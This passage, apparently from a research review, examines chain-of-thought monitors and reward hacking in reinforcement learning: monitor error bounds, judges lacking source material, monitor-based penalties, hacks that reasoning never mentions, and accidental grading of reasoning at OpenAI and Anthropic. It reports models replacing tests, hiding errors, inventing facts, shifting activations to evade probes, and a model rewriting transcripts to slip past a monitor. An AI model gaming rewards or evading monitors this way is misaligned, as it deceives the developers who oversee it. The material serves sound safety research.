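Anwar and colleagues describe a real monitor as approximating two things. It predicts the output from the chain of thought with probabilities q(O | X, Z), while the agent's actual probabilities are π(O | X, Z). It then judges that output with v(Y | X, O), while the correct judgement is g(Y | X, O). If ε measures how far the monitor's final probabilities lie from the ideal monitor's, the loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), and

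ε ≤ E[KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))].

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) when outcomes follow p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when q gives a low probability to outcomes that are common under p. E is the average over the prompts, chains of thought and outputs that actually occur. The first term is the information gap, which is large when the monitor predicts poorly what the agent does after writing a given text. The second is the elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it were given the exact output.

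Suppose an agent writes that it will tidy up the test files, and then disables the tests 90% of the time. A monitor that estimates this chance at 70% has an information gap of about 0.12. The formula allows an accuracy loss of up to 48 points, but the monitor loses none, because it still flags these attempts and is right 90% of the time. A monitor that estimates the chance at 10% labels them honest and is right only 10% of the time. GPT-4o's two misses are elicitation errors, since it identified what the agent had done but judged it acceptable.

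Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to encode their reasoning secretly. If a model learns to do this, they point out, its best monitor is a copy of itself, since q then equals π and the information gap disappears. The copy has to be up to date. In their experiments on the Python tasks, the monitor was the agent's original model before any training, so it was not updated as the agent's behavior changed.

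Both error terms, like E+ and E−, are averages over what the policy currently writes, so they can grow during training even if the monitor doesn't change. A text that the monitor would badly misjudge adds nothing to either term until the policy starts to write it.

Carefully measuring a monitor's errors before training can reveal little about how well it will work during training, as one of Anwar and colleagues' smaller experiments shows. For the mathematics task whose checker accepted any negative number, they replaced the monitor with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which at first flagged 53% of honest solutions. They rewrote its prompt to describe the exploit and list legitimate techniques, and the false positive rate fell to 13% on a fixed set of examples. They then trained three agents against it. Two hardly hacked at all, but the third hacked in nearly every attempt and the monitor's accuracy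 collapsed.

With the original monitor, the agents on this task ended up hacking in 97% of attempts, and the monitor's accuracy was 6%. A monitor that called every attempt genuine would have scored about 3%, so the text may have stopped giving any grounds for suspicion. The monitor's accuracy, though far worse than a coin toss, therefore doesn't establish that the text was obfuscating in Baker and colleagues' sense.

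### The same judge with and without the source

A better monitor does not help if it cannot see the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by giving a language model judge the same instructions with and without the material that an answer had to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they gave no basis for an estimate. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only this answer. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

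Three judges assessed claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The score averages the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left alone, so guessing earns 50%. Adding the source raised the score by about twenty points, while changing the judge moved it by about two, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

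Kumar and colleagues explain this with the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing can't recover a distinction that is missing from the input. For the same reason, the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' theory has to give equal scores to episodes that look alike to it. A judge can partly make up for a missing source with general knowledge, which may be why the uninformed judges did slightly better than chance.

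A judge does not need the whole source, and some added text makes its judgments worse. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge benefits from the particular evidence that separates good work from bad, and a developer who adds more text can make that evidence harder to find or confuse the judge.

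Kumar and colleagues also let a system revise its work in response to the judge. On an instruction-following test, the system's first answers met 84% of the requirements. When it revised them on the advice of a judge that had seen neither the task nor its requirements, they met only 70%. Answers revised without any advice met 87%, and answers revised using a correct list of the failures met 90%. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but a judge that saw the user's request and not the detailed constraints lowered the score nearly as much.

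These results concern finished answers, and no model trained against the judge, so they show which distinctions a policy could exploit but not that any policy would. The theory behind the study was also less well supported than the comparisons. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable claims in advance and tested 81 of them, and 32 met the standard they had set.

### Random errors and learnable ones

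Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against real monitors and against simulated ones that made mistakes at random. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The model wrote no chain of thought in these runs, so the results apply to chain-of-thought monitors only by analogy, though those monitors also judge material that the model being trained produces.

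The model trained on three tasks, and most of the findings come from the programming task. The prompt mentioned that `run_tests()` would check the program. If the model's answer defined a function with that name, it replaced the real one. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. Without a monitor, the model learned to substitute its own tests in all ten runs.

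Wong and colleagues then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor raised a flag. One monitor was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which read the problem and the answer. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They had trained it on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. They also simulated monitors by flipping a fixed share of the true labels at random. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

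A comparison of average rewards helps to explain this. Under the 90% monitor, a hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.8. When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 · 3 = 1.55 before penalties. Wong and colleagues put the figure after penalties at about 1.25, so trying paid better than hacking. (They describe the deduction as falling on 10% of correct attempts, but 1.25 is what remains if it falls on 10% of all honest attempts.)

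More generally, let w be the size of the penalty relative to the reward for passing the tests, and s the share of problems that the model can solve. If false alarms are equally likely for correct and incorrect attempts, honest work has the higher average reward when

w · (recall − false positive rate) > 1 − s.

Only the 90% row in this table uses figures that Wong and colleagues calculated. The other rows come from applying the same calculation to their reported error rates, with w = 1 and s = 0.35.

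| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, before training | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The large judge was 86% accurate before training, but this overstates how well it caught hacks, because most of its errors were missed hacks. The simulated 90% monitor caught far more hacks from the start, so the randomness of its errors isn't the only reason it succeeded. The simulated 70% monitor is a fairer comparison. Hacking earns 0.75 points more reward than not hacking under that monitor, but only slightly more under the judge, so the judge should have protected much better against hacking. It did no better, which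 suggests that its errors got worse during training. However, hacking earns the higher reward under both, so it isn't very impressive that the 70% monitor did as well as the real monitors.

Monitor errors that follow a pattern get worse during training. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of the hacks that a model writes at first. One misses the rest at random, so every kind of hack earns an average reward of 0.8, and rewording a hack doesn't raise it. The other misses every hack with a certain feature, which 10% of the initial hacks have. Those hacks earn 3.5, and all others earn 0.5. Training favours the feature until every hack has it, and this monitor's recall drops from 90% to zero.

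In the theory, a policy's average overestimation before training is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce. The outcome depends more on the highest apparent return of any bad episode that the policy can learn to produce reliably. Random errors reduce that return because every kind of hack is penalized in the long run, while a consistent blind spot leaves one kind of hack with its full reward. The careless clicks of the human raters in 2017 averaged out, but the errors caused by their camera angle persisted. Random errors can still cause harm in other ways, since a user who reruns an agent until no flag appears will eventually get past a noisy monitor.

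Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, two judges with nearly identical scores before training, provide more direct evidence. They were 85.7% and 85.2% accurate on the same examples, and each caught 67% of hacks. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, but only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B, hardly more than before training. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though they tested only four and call for more. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

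Hacks that the judge, Qwen3 235B, missed were more likely to come with explanations, or with code that made the replaced tests look like ordinary testing. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks after training without a monitor, and in 29% after training with this judge's verdict in the reward, even though the judge was instructed not to treat comments and explanations as faithful. Each of these features was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single one accounts for its failure. Other judges shared these weaknesses. In three runs where Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

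The probe's errors grew in two stages. The model first moved towards hacks that the probe would have missed even before training. Later, after hacking had become the model's main strategy, its activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues showed this by running the text through the original model and comparing the scores. A list of the probe's errors compiled before training would have included those from the first stage but not the second, because training created the later errors by changing the probe's input.

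Another probe was trained on hacks from three earlier runs of the same programming task. When those three runs were repeated with this probe in the reward, hacking never took hold and the activations didn't shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted as much as they had with the original probe. Training the probe on specific hacks therefore prevented the shift only when the new run almost exactly repeated an earlier one.

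### How strong a penalty to use

A weak penalty fails to deter hacking even if the model does nothing to evade the monitor. If a flag subtracts only half the reward for passing the tests, a hack earns 2.0 points even under a perfect monitor, while an honest attempt earns 1.55. As this calculation predicts, the model still hacked in Wong and colleagues' runs with light or infrequent penalties.

To examine stronger penalties, one study measured the monitor's influence as the average size of its penalty divided by the other rewards, over the first 20 training steps. Greater influence correlated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and, more weakly, with a larger shift in activations away from what the probe could detect. A penalty large enough to discourage hacking thus also increases the reward for evading the monitor.

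In 40% of runs with a probe, a double penalty and deductions proportional to the probe's score, the model collapsed into returning useless answers. In a typical case, nearly all of the flags before the collapse were false alarms. Most attempts at a problem earned negative rewards, but a few worthless answers were not flagged, so they scored higher than honest attempts that failed. Training then made the worthless answers more common, so the policy learned to exploit the monitor's false alarms rather than its misses. By the theory's definitions, this is overjustification relative to the policy before the collapse, because both the monitor's underestimation and the true value of the work fell.

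False alarms can also make a monitor less able to detect hacks, even when the training run looks like a complete success. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started hacking, but the probe at first flagged about 60% of its answers. Over 400 steps, the model's activations shifted until the flags had almost disappeared. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would probably have missed many hacks if the model had started hacking later.

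Instead of penalizing flagged attempts, a developer can leave them out of the training update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. With probes, screening completely prevented the shift in activations, but the model still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With language model judges, screening made no improvement.

Even with a monitor that matched the labels perfectly, screening failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if the program was wrong and passed the model's own tests. A correct program that also replaced the tests therefore stayed in the training data and earned full reward. As a result, replacing tests became more common, and this behaviour leads to hacking.

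### Easier problems and two other tasks

The condition above also depends on s, the share of problems that the model can solve. On a problem it never solves, a monitor with w = 1 would have to be perfect just to make hacking and trying equally rewarding. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with three training sets, on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without a monitor, it learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

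The way training compares attempts probably explains this result. In a group of 16 attempts, a single hack has an advantage of +3.9 if no other attempt passes, but only +0.9 if eight honest attempts also pass. Training then reinforces the model's first few hacks less, and reinforces its honest successes alongside them. The condition can't explain the result, because a hack always earns more than an average honest attempt when there is no monitor.

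Wong and colleagues tested their improvements on two non-programming tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it wrote short biographies with a reward that gave double weight to detail, and learned to invent facts. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe.

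On the medical task, these changes reduced hacking by 22 to 23 points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved probe flagged nearly half of the good answers in tests before training, but the model's accuracy fell by only slightly more than one point because screening only discards flagged attempts. On the biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of hacks in tests before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking became established during training.

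## Concealment without a penalty, and penalties without concealment

When a reward depends only on the output, an open hack and a silent hack that produce the same output get the same reward. The theory then predicts that training will favour hacking, but gives no reason to expect the hacking to become harder to notice. When a grader also reads the chain of thought and lowers the score for signs of hacking, the theory predicts that an optimal policy will leave those signs out, however small the deduction. Neither prediction fits all of the evidence from 2025 and 2026. In one experiment, the reasoning misled monitors although nothing rewarded it for looking good. In several commercial training runs, developers accidentally let graders read the reasoning, and nobody has found a clear loss of monitorability.

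### Hacks that the reasoning never mentioned

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on three tasks. The reward did not depend on the chain of thought, and they used no monitor in training. For each task, they trained two copies of the model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the instruction and the other with a reward that contradicted it.

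| Task | Instruction | What the misspecified reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | Answers over the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses fairly (people had liked them equally) | 0.9 for the response labelled as Gemini's, 0.1 for Claude's |
| Coding | Write a program that passes all the tests | Programs that pass at least one of ten tests and fail at least one |

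The models trained on the misspecified rewards hacked in 59% to 67% of their attempts at the coding task and at least 93% of their attempts at the other two tasks. The models trained on the correct rewards averaged 5%. All of their hacks came from the coding task, where a program counts as a hack if it passes some tests and fails others, so an honest attempt that is nearly correct can also count.

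A separate model, gpt-5.6-luna, then acted as the monitor. It read the instruction, the question and the chain of thought, but not the output, and decided whether the monitored model was pursuing some other aim. On average, it flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, models reasoned mostly about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times the permitted number of words. On the judging task, they rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

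All three reward functions had access to the whole output but rewarded the wrong thing. The theory's proof still applies to such reward functions, but it implies nothing about the reasoning, because the reasoning did not affect the score.

### Scoring a monitor with g-mean²

Yan and Hewitt measured monitorability with a score called g-mean², which they took from Guan and colleagues' study at OpenAI. In its simplest form it is

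g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate).

This score, the squared geometric mean, is the share of bad episodes that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good episodes that it leaves alone. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 despite full recall, because its false positive rate is 100%, and a monitor that flags nothing also scores 0.

The score has two versions. The "reward-intent" version uses the formula above, and the monitor should flag every episode from a wrongly trained model, whether or not the model hacked in it. In the "intervention" version, the monitor needs to flag only as many hacks as the wrong reward caused. For example, gpt-oss-20b hacked in 67% of coding attempts after training on the wrong reward and in 15% after training on the right one. The wrong reward therefore accounts for 52 of the 67 points, or about 78% of the hacks,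 and a monitor that flags 78% of them gets a perfect recall score. The second factor in this version is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of the wrongly trained model's non-hacking episodes that the monitor leaves unflagged, and the share of all the correctly trained model's episodes that it leaves unflagged.

Across all tasks and models, the averages were 0.17 for reward intent and 0.13 for intervention. The highest single value was 0.34, and no value on the judging task exceeded 0.04.

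A monitor can get a low score even if its flags are reliable. A monitor that flags at random half the time has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 50%, so it scores 0.25, which is better than either average. A monitor that flags 18% of hacks and no honest work scores only 0.18, although each of its flags is conclusive and the random flags carry no information. The scores in this experiment were low mainly because the monitor missed most of the hacks, so its flags may still have been informative.

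### Reasoning about the prompt

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt asks for, and learns to maximize the reward anyway. This is plausible because the training algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons about keeping to the word limit, accidentally writes too much, and earns the reward. Training then reinforces the compliant reasoning together with the long answer. Such accidents could happen from the start, because the researchers set each limit at a length that about 10% of the untrained model's answers exceeded. The model never has to consider breaking the limit, so its reasoning may contain no plan for a monitor to find.

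The reasoning still affected the answers, though. When Yan and Hewitt gave untrained models the reasoning that the trained ones had written for the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The reasoning listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer without stating that it should be long. Replacing the weaker monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with gpt-5.6-luna raised the average reward-intent score from 0.05 to 0.17, partly because the stronger monitor detected when a list was too long for the limit. On the judging task, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one. This suggests that the weaker monitor failed on length partly because it misinterpreted evidence in the reasoning, while on judging the evidence was probably missing.

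The instruction contradicted the reward in all of these runs, which might have caused the low intervention scores. To test this, the researchers repeated the length task without mentioning the limit in the prompt. Two models still exceeded the limit every time, and the third did so in 66% of cases. The average intervention score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 when the prompt stated the limit, so scores can be low without the contradiction. But a model that doesn't know about a limit can't be hiding that it broke it, so this version of the task measures how well a reader can predict a long answer rather than how well they can detect misbehaviour.

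The word "degrades" in the title also implies a decline that the experiment can't establish. Monitorability stayed low while the hack rate rose, and before training there were hardly any hacks on which to measure it. So the results show that a model can learn to hack without its reasoning ever revealing it, but not that the reasoning used to be more revealing. A monitor that could count the words in the answer would have caught the length hacks. The result matters most for hacks that a developer hasn't thought of and so wouldn't know how to check for.

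### Two frontier runs at OpenAI

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether a monitor can identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or predict a measurable property of the output, such as reward hacking.

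The researchers tracked these scores through two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI says one reason to expect this is that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer. It also says training could reduce monitorability even if no one grades the reasoning. A length limit gives the model an incentive to write less, and a model may find good answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to end in bad ones. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

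This is compatible with Yan and Hewitt's result, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's score averages over many behaviours, most of which the training run was not especially likely to teach. Yan and Hewitt looked only at the hack that training had just taught. They also point out that when an evaluation adds a cue to the input, the reasoning often mentions the cue, so a monitor can succeed by matching the two. A model that reasons about whatever is in its prompt would do well on such a test and could still fail to mention a habit it had picked up in training. OpenAI's evaluations of output properties don't share this weakness. But scores vary widely around the average, and on Scruples, a task about sycophancy, OpenAI found very low monitorability.

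### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the graders used to train its recent models could read the chain of thought. These graders are language models that read an episode and give it a score that feeds into the reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had received an early draft, examines the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found it by running a new system that automatically detects such grading on past training.

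OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the grading had done little harm. First, graders that saw the chain of thought gave much the same scores as graders that didn't. Second, the monitorability score from Guan and colleagues' study stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

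The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, but small effects are harder to exclude because two graders that can't see the reasoning also disagree when their prompts differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, an influence of the reasoning on 1% of scores would be indistinguishable from that disagreement.

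A small influence could still matter if it were concentrated on one kind of statement. The review describes a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those episodes. They would be 0.1% of the 1.5% affected, or 15 in every million episodes. (The review gives a share ten times as high, which appears to be a slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning its goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. Its reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but it would no longer provide early evidence that something was wrong with the model. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

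Whether so little pressure can have an effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. The reviewer guesses that it could have used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning influenced 1% of the affected grader's scores, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI responded with its own experiments, in which grading did not change various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties tested, but noted that others may change at a different speed. The review also says that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

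Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's document gives a figure only for Mythos Preview, although Redwood's review applies the 8% to all three models.

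Anthropic writes that it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, and thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. This is therefore not a case in which tests found no harm. In the one relevant test Anthropic reports, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems. The model therefore wasn't relying on a hidden code there, but it could still have left things out of its reasoning.

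Anthropic had made similar errors before the one in April. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists one in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples but fell near the end of training. It also describes a case in Opus 4 that resulted from unclear priorities. The post praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes, which shows how hard they are to notice from outside. There was also a later error, if a news item on the trading platform Webull is accurate. It reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimates the leakage at 2.7% or more of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists the exposure of reasoning to grading among the problems disclosed.

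### What separates the cases

Three differences explain much of this: how much pressure there was on the reasoning, whether cheating paid, and whether cheating required written steps.

| Training | Pressure on the reasoning | Did cheating pay? | Did it need written steps? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 agent, tests only | None | Yes | No | Recall rose to nearly 100% |
| The same kind of agent, with the monitor in the reward | A flag cost the whole reward | Yes | No | Recall fell to almost zero |
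| Yan and Hewitt's models | None | Yes | No | Monitor missed 82% of hacks |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Grader saw it in 1.5% of episodes | Not reported | Varied | No measured loss |
| Mythos Preview | Reward code saw it in about 8% of episodes | Sometimes | Varied | Unknown |

The clearest difference between OpenAI's experiment and the accidents is the amount of pressure. The theory treats any advantage as decisive because it describes the end point of training, but a real run stops long before that. Redwood Research uses a rule of thumb for such runs. If the reasoning's effect on the reward is a ten-thousandth as large as the reward's total variation, training needs ten thousand times as many episodes to change the reasoning as much as it would if the reasoning determined the whole reward. A habit that disappears after 1,000 episodes under full pressure would then last for about ten million. The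 reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this scaling but doesn't claim to have confirmed it.

The second difference matters because penalties can train a model to hide its plans to cheat only if it writes such plans down. In OpenAI's experiment, the agent cheated often and wrote down its plans, so the monitor had many to penalize. If a model can't gain reward by cheating on a task, its reasoning contains few such plans, and a grader that reads the reasoning does little to train the model to hide them. Anthropic observed some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, but doesn't say whether it occurred in the three areas where the reward code could see the reasoning.

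Much like Korbak and colleagues, Anthropic argues that a model needs to write out its reasoning for complicated tasks, and it expects Mythos Preview to be worse at doing such a task covertly than openly. The model gains a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, which shows that it can do some work that the text doesn't reflect. That work must happen almost entirely in parallel, so it can't replace a long chain of steps. But the need to write things out offers little protection against behaviour that takes no working out, such as writing too much, preferring Gemini's answer, leaving a bug in a program, or having a goal and not mentioning it. Redwood Research likewise expects training against the chain of thought to affect mostly a model's propensity to write out its reasoning, not its need to do so.

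The protection may also shrink as models grow. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI trained each model size only once, so the comparison is rough.

The first and third rows of the table don't differ in any of these ways. In both, nothing put pressure on the reasoning, cheating raised the reward, and the hack was easy. Yet OpenAI's agent mentioned its cheating in its reasoning, and Yan and Hewitt's models didn't. The prompt may be the reason. OpenAI's agent was told to make the tests pass, and its reward measured the same thing. An agent that reasons about how to make tests pass will sooner or later consider changing them. Yan and Hewitt's prompts didn't indicate what the reward favoured, and when the researchers added a description of it during training, the models began to mention it. The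 kind of hack probably matters too. An agent has to choose to edit a test, whereas its answers can gradually get longer without any decision to break the rule.

Because the same model writes both the reasoning and the output, training it to keep something out of its answers may also teach it to keep that out of its reasoning. Both Redwood posts suggest that effects like this probably matter more than the accidents. In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output. A model can also inherit the habit from older models. Anthropic trains its models on transcripts from their predecessors early in training, and some of the oldest predecessors had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

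### Repairing only what the monitor reveals

Developers who don't include a monitor's output in the reward still act on what it detects. Anthropic doesn't train directly against the monitors used on its training runs, but when they detect a reward hack, it looks for the flaw in the environment and fixes it. Redwood Research shares Korbak and colleagues' concern that selecting against observed hacks may favour hacks that go unnoticed.

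This selection is much weaker than a penalty. A penalty lets a silent hack earn more reward than an open one, so the model can gain by hiding. Repairing a flaw ends the reward for both kinds of hack. The developer's repairs select which flaws remain, and a flaw remains if the monitor misses every hack that exploits it.

One correct flag can be enough to expose a flaw, so even a poor monitor is useful here. If a monitor has an 18% chance of catching each hack, and its misses are independent, the chance that 20 hacks all go undetected is about 2%. The calculation fails when the monitor misses the same kind of hack every time. A preference for Gemini's answers that never shows in the reasoning could persist through thousands of episodes, and the occasional flag would look like a false alarm.

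Anthropic's tests of its training monitor give some idea of which flaws would remain. The monitor flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as a severe problem. The hacks it didn't detect reliably included some in which the model completes only the graded part of a task, and one in which it states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. If all the hacks in the set were equally common, repairing the flaws behind the detected ones would remove about 90% of the hacking and leave only hacks that the monitor tends to miss.

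Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic regards the second test as unrealistically harsh because its models don't train against the monitor. Repairs across several generations of models also amount to repeated attempts, but with far fewer rounds and without any model seeing the monitor's reasoning.

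New training tasks meant to correct a behaviour can give a model an incentive to hide it if they also reward success. After staff saw Mythos Preview take destructive shortcuts in early internal use, Anthropic added environments that penalized such behaviour and gave no reward for completing the task. A model that took the same shortcut covertly would therefore gain nothing by it.

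## Giving the evaluator more information or a better model of what it cannot see

When an evaluator has a partial view, standard reward learning goes wrong because it treats each choice as if the evaluator had seen the whole episode. A developer can either correct for what the evaluator didn't see or change what it sees. Lang and colleagues study the first approach for human evaluators. For chain-of-thought monitors, researchers have mostly tried the second, by training models to write more revealing text.

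### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

Suppose the learning algorithm is given the evaluator's belief B. In the CUDA example, it can then treat the quiet log's apparent return of −2 as an average over two possible histories, one where the agent stopped and one where it hid a failure. It can look for a separate return for each history such that the two average to −2, instead of assigning −2 to both.

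Theorem 5.2 describes how much the evaluator's choices then reveal about the true return G. A different return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must be a sum of rewards for individual states, because every return in this theory has that form. The evaluator's expectation of it must also be zero for every observation, so that adding it to G changes no apparent return. Lang and colleagues write this as G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ and call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. If the set contains only zero, the choices determine G up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can settle the question, since the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons.

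The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both ways of succeeding are truly worth 11 points. An evaluator who finds them equally likely, but values success with ordinary logging at 1 and success with suppressed errors at 21, would also expect 11 from the log and so make all the same choices as one who values both at 11. If the algorithm settled on these values, then at a success rate of 50%, hiding errors would seem worth 8 points on average and ordinary logging −1.5. The algorithm would choose to hide errors despite having a perfect model of the evaluator's belief.

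In the NumPy example, the quiet log also has two explanations, but there is no ambiguity. To leave the apparent returns unchanged, G′ would have to raise the return of one explanation, lower that of the other and change nothing else, and no assignment of rewards to individual states can do that.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction by repeating their simulations with the correct B built into the learning algorithm.

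| Example | Standard learning | True value | With the correct B | True value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_hide = 0.5 | Hides errors | 3 | Hides errors | 3 | 3.5 |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_hide = 0.9 | Installs with ordinary logging | −2.5 | Stops | 1 | 1 |
| NumPy, p_default = 0.9 | Stops | 0 | Default logging | 2 | 2 |
| NumPy, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose logging | 1.5 | Default logging | 2 | 2 |

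The correction reached the optimum in three of four cases. The ambiguity explains the failure in the first row, but it is also present in the second, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. Of the three successes, the theory therefore explains only the two NumPy ones. All three successful agents let the evaluator underrate them, by 5.4 points on average in the CUDA case, because they are no longer rewarded for looking good. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which the correction can backfire, because some return functions that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than standard learning does.

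In practice, nobody knows B exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small mistakes about B when there is no ambiguity. If the algorithm's version of B is off by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where ‖G‖ is the size of the true return and Q is a number that depends only on B. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but Q can be very large if B comes close to having an ambiguity.

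A simplified version of the NumPy example shows why. Suppose the algorithm is given that stopping after Python is worth 0. The evaluator assigns a 10% probability to a silent success, which is worth 5, so the quiet log appears to be worth 0.5. If the algorithm uses 12% instead, it infers that a silent success is worth 0.5 / 0.12, or about 4.2. This is still more than the 4 points for a success with verbose logging, so it makes the right choice. The same error of two percentage points matters more when the evaluator hardly considers a silent success, because their evaluation then provides little information about its value. If the true probability is 1% and the algorithm uses 3%, the inferred value is 0.05 / 0.03, or about 1.7, and the algorithm chooses verbose logging.

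### An evaluator that knows the policy

Lang and colleagues consider an unrealistic case in which the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the exact policy and the environment. J_obs then equals J, because the return the evaluator expects for each observation is the average true return of the episodes that produce it. The evaluator wouldn't even need to observe anything, because it could calculate J from the policy and the environment.

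However, the evaluator's ratings are correct only on average. It still overrates some episodes and underrates others by the same total amount, so E+ equals E−. In the earlier example with equal numbers of honest attempts and silent hacks, an informed evaluator would give each unflagged pass 0.35. That overrates every successful hack by 0.35 and underrates every genuine solution by 0.65.

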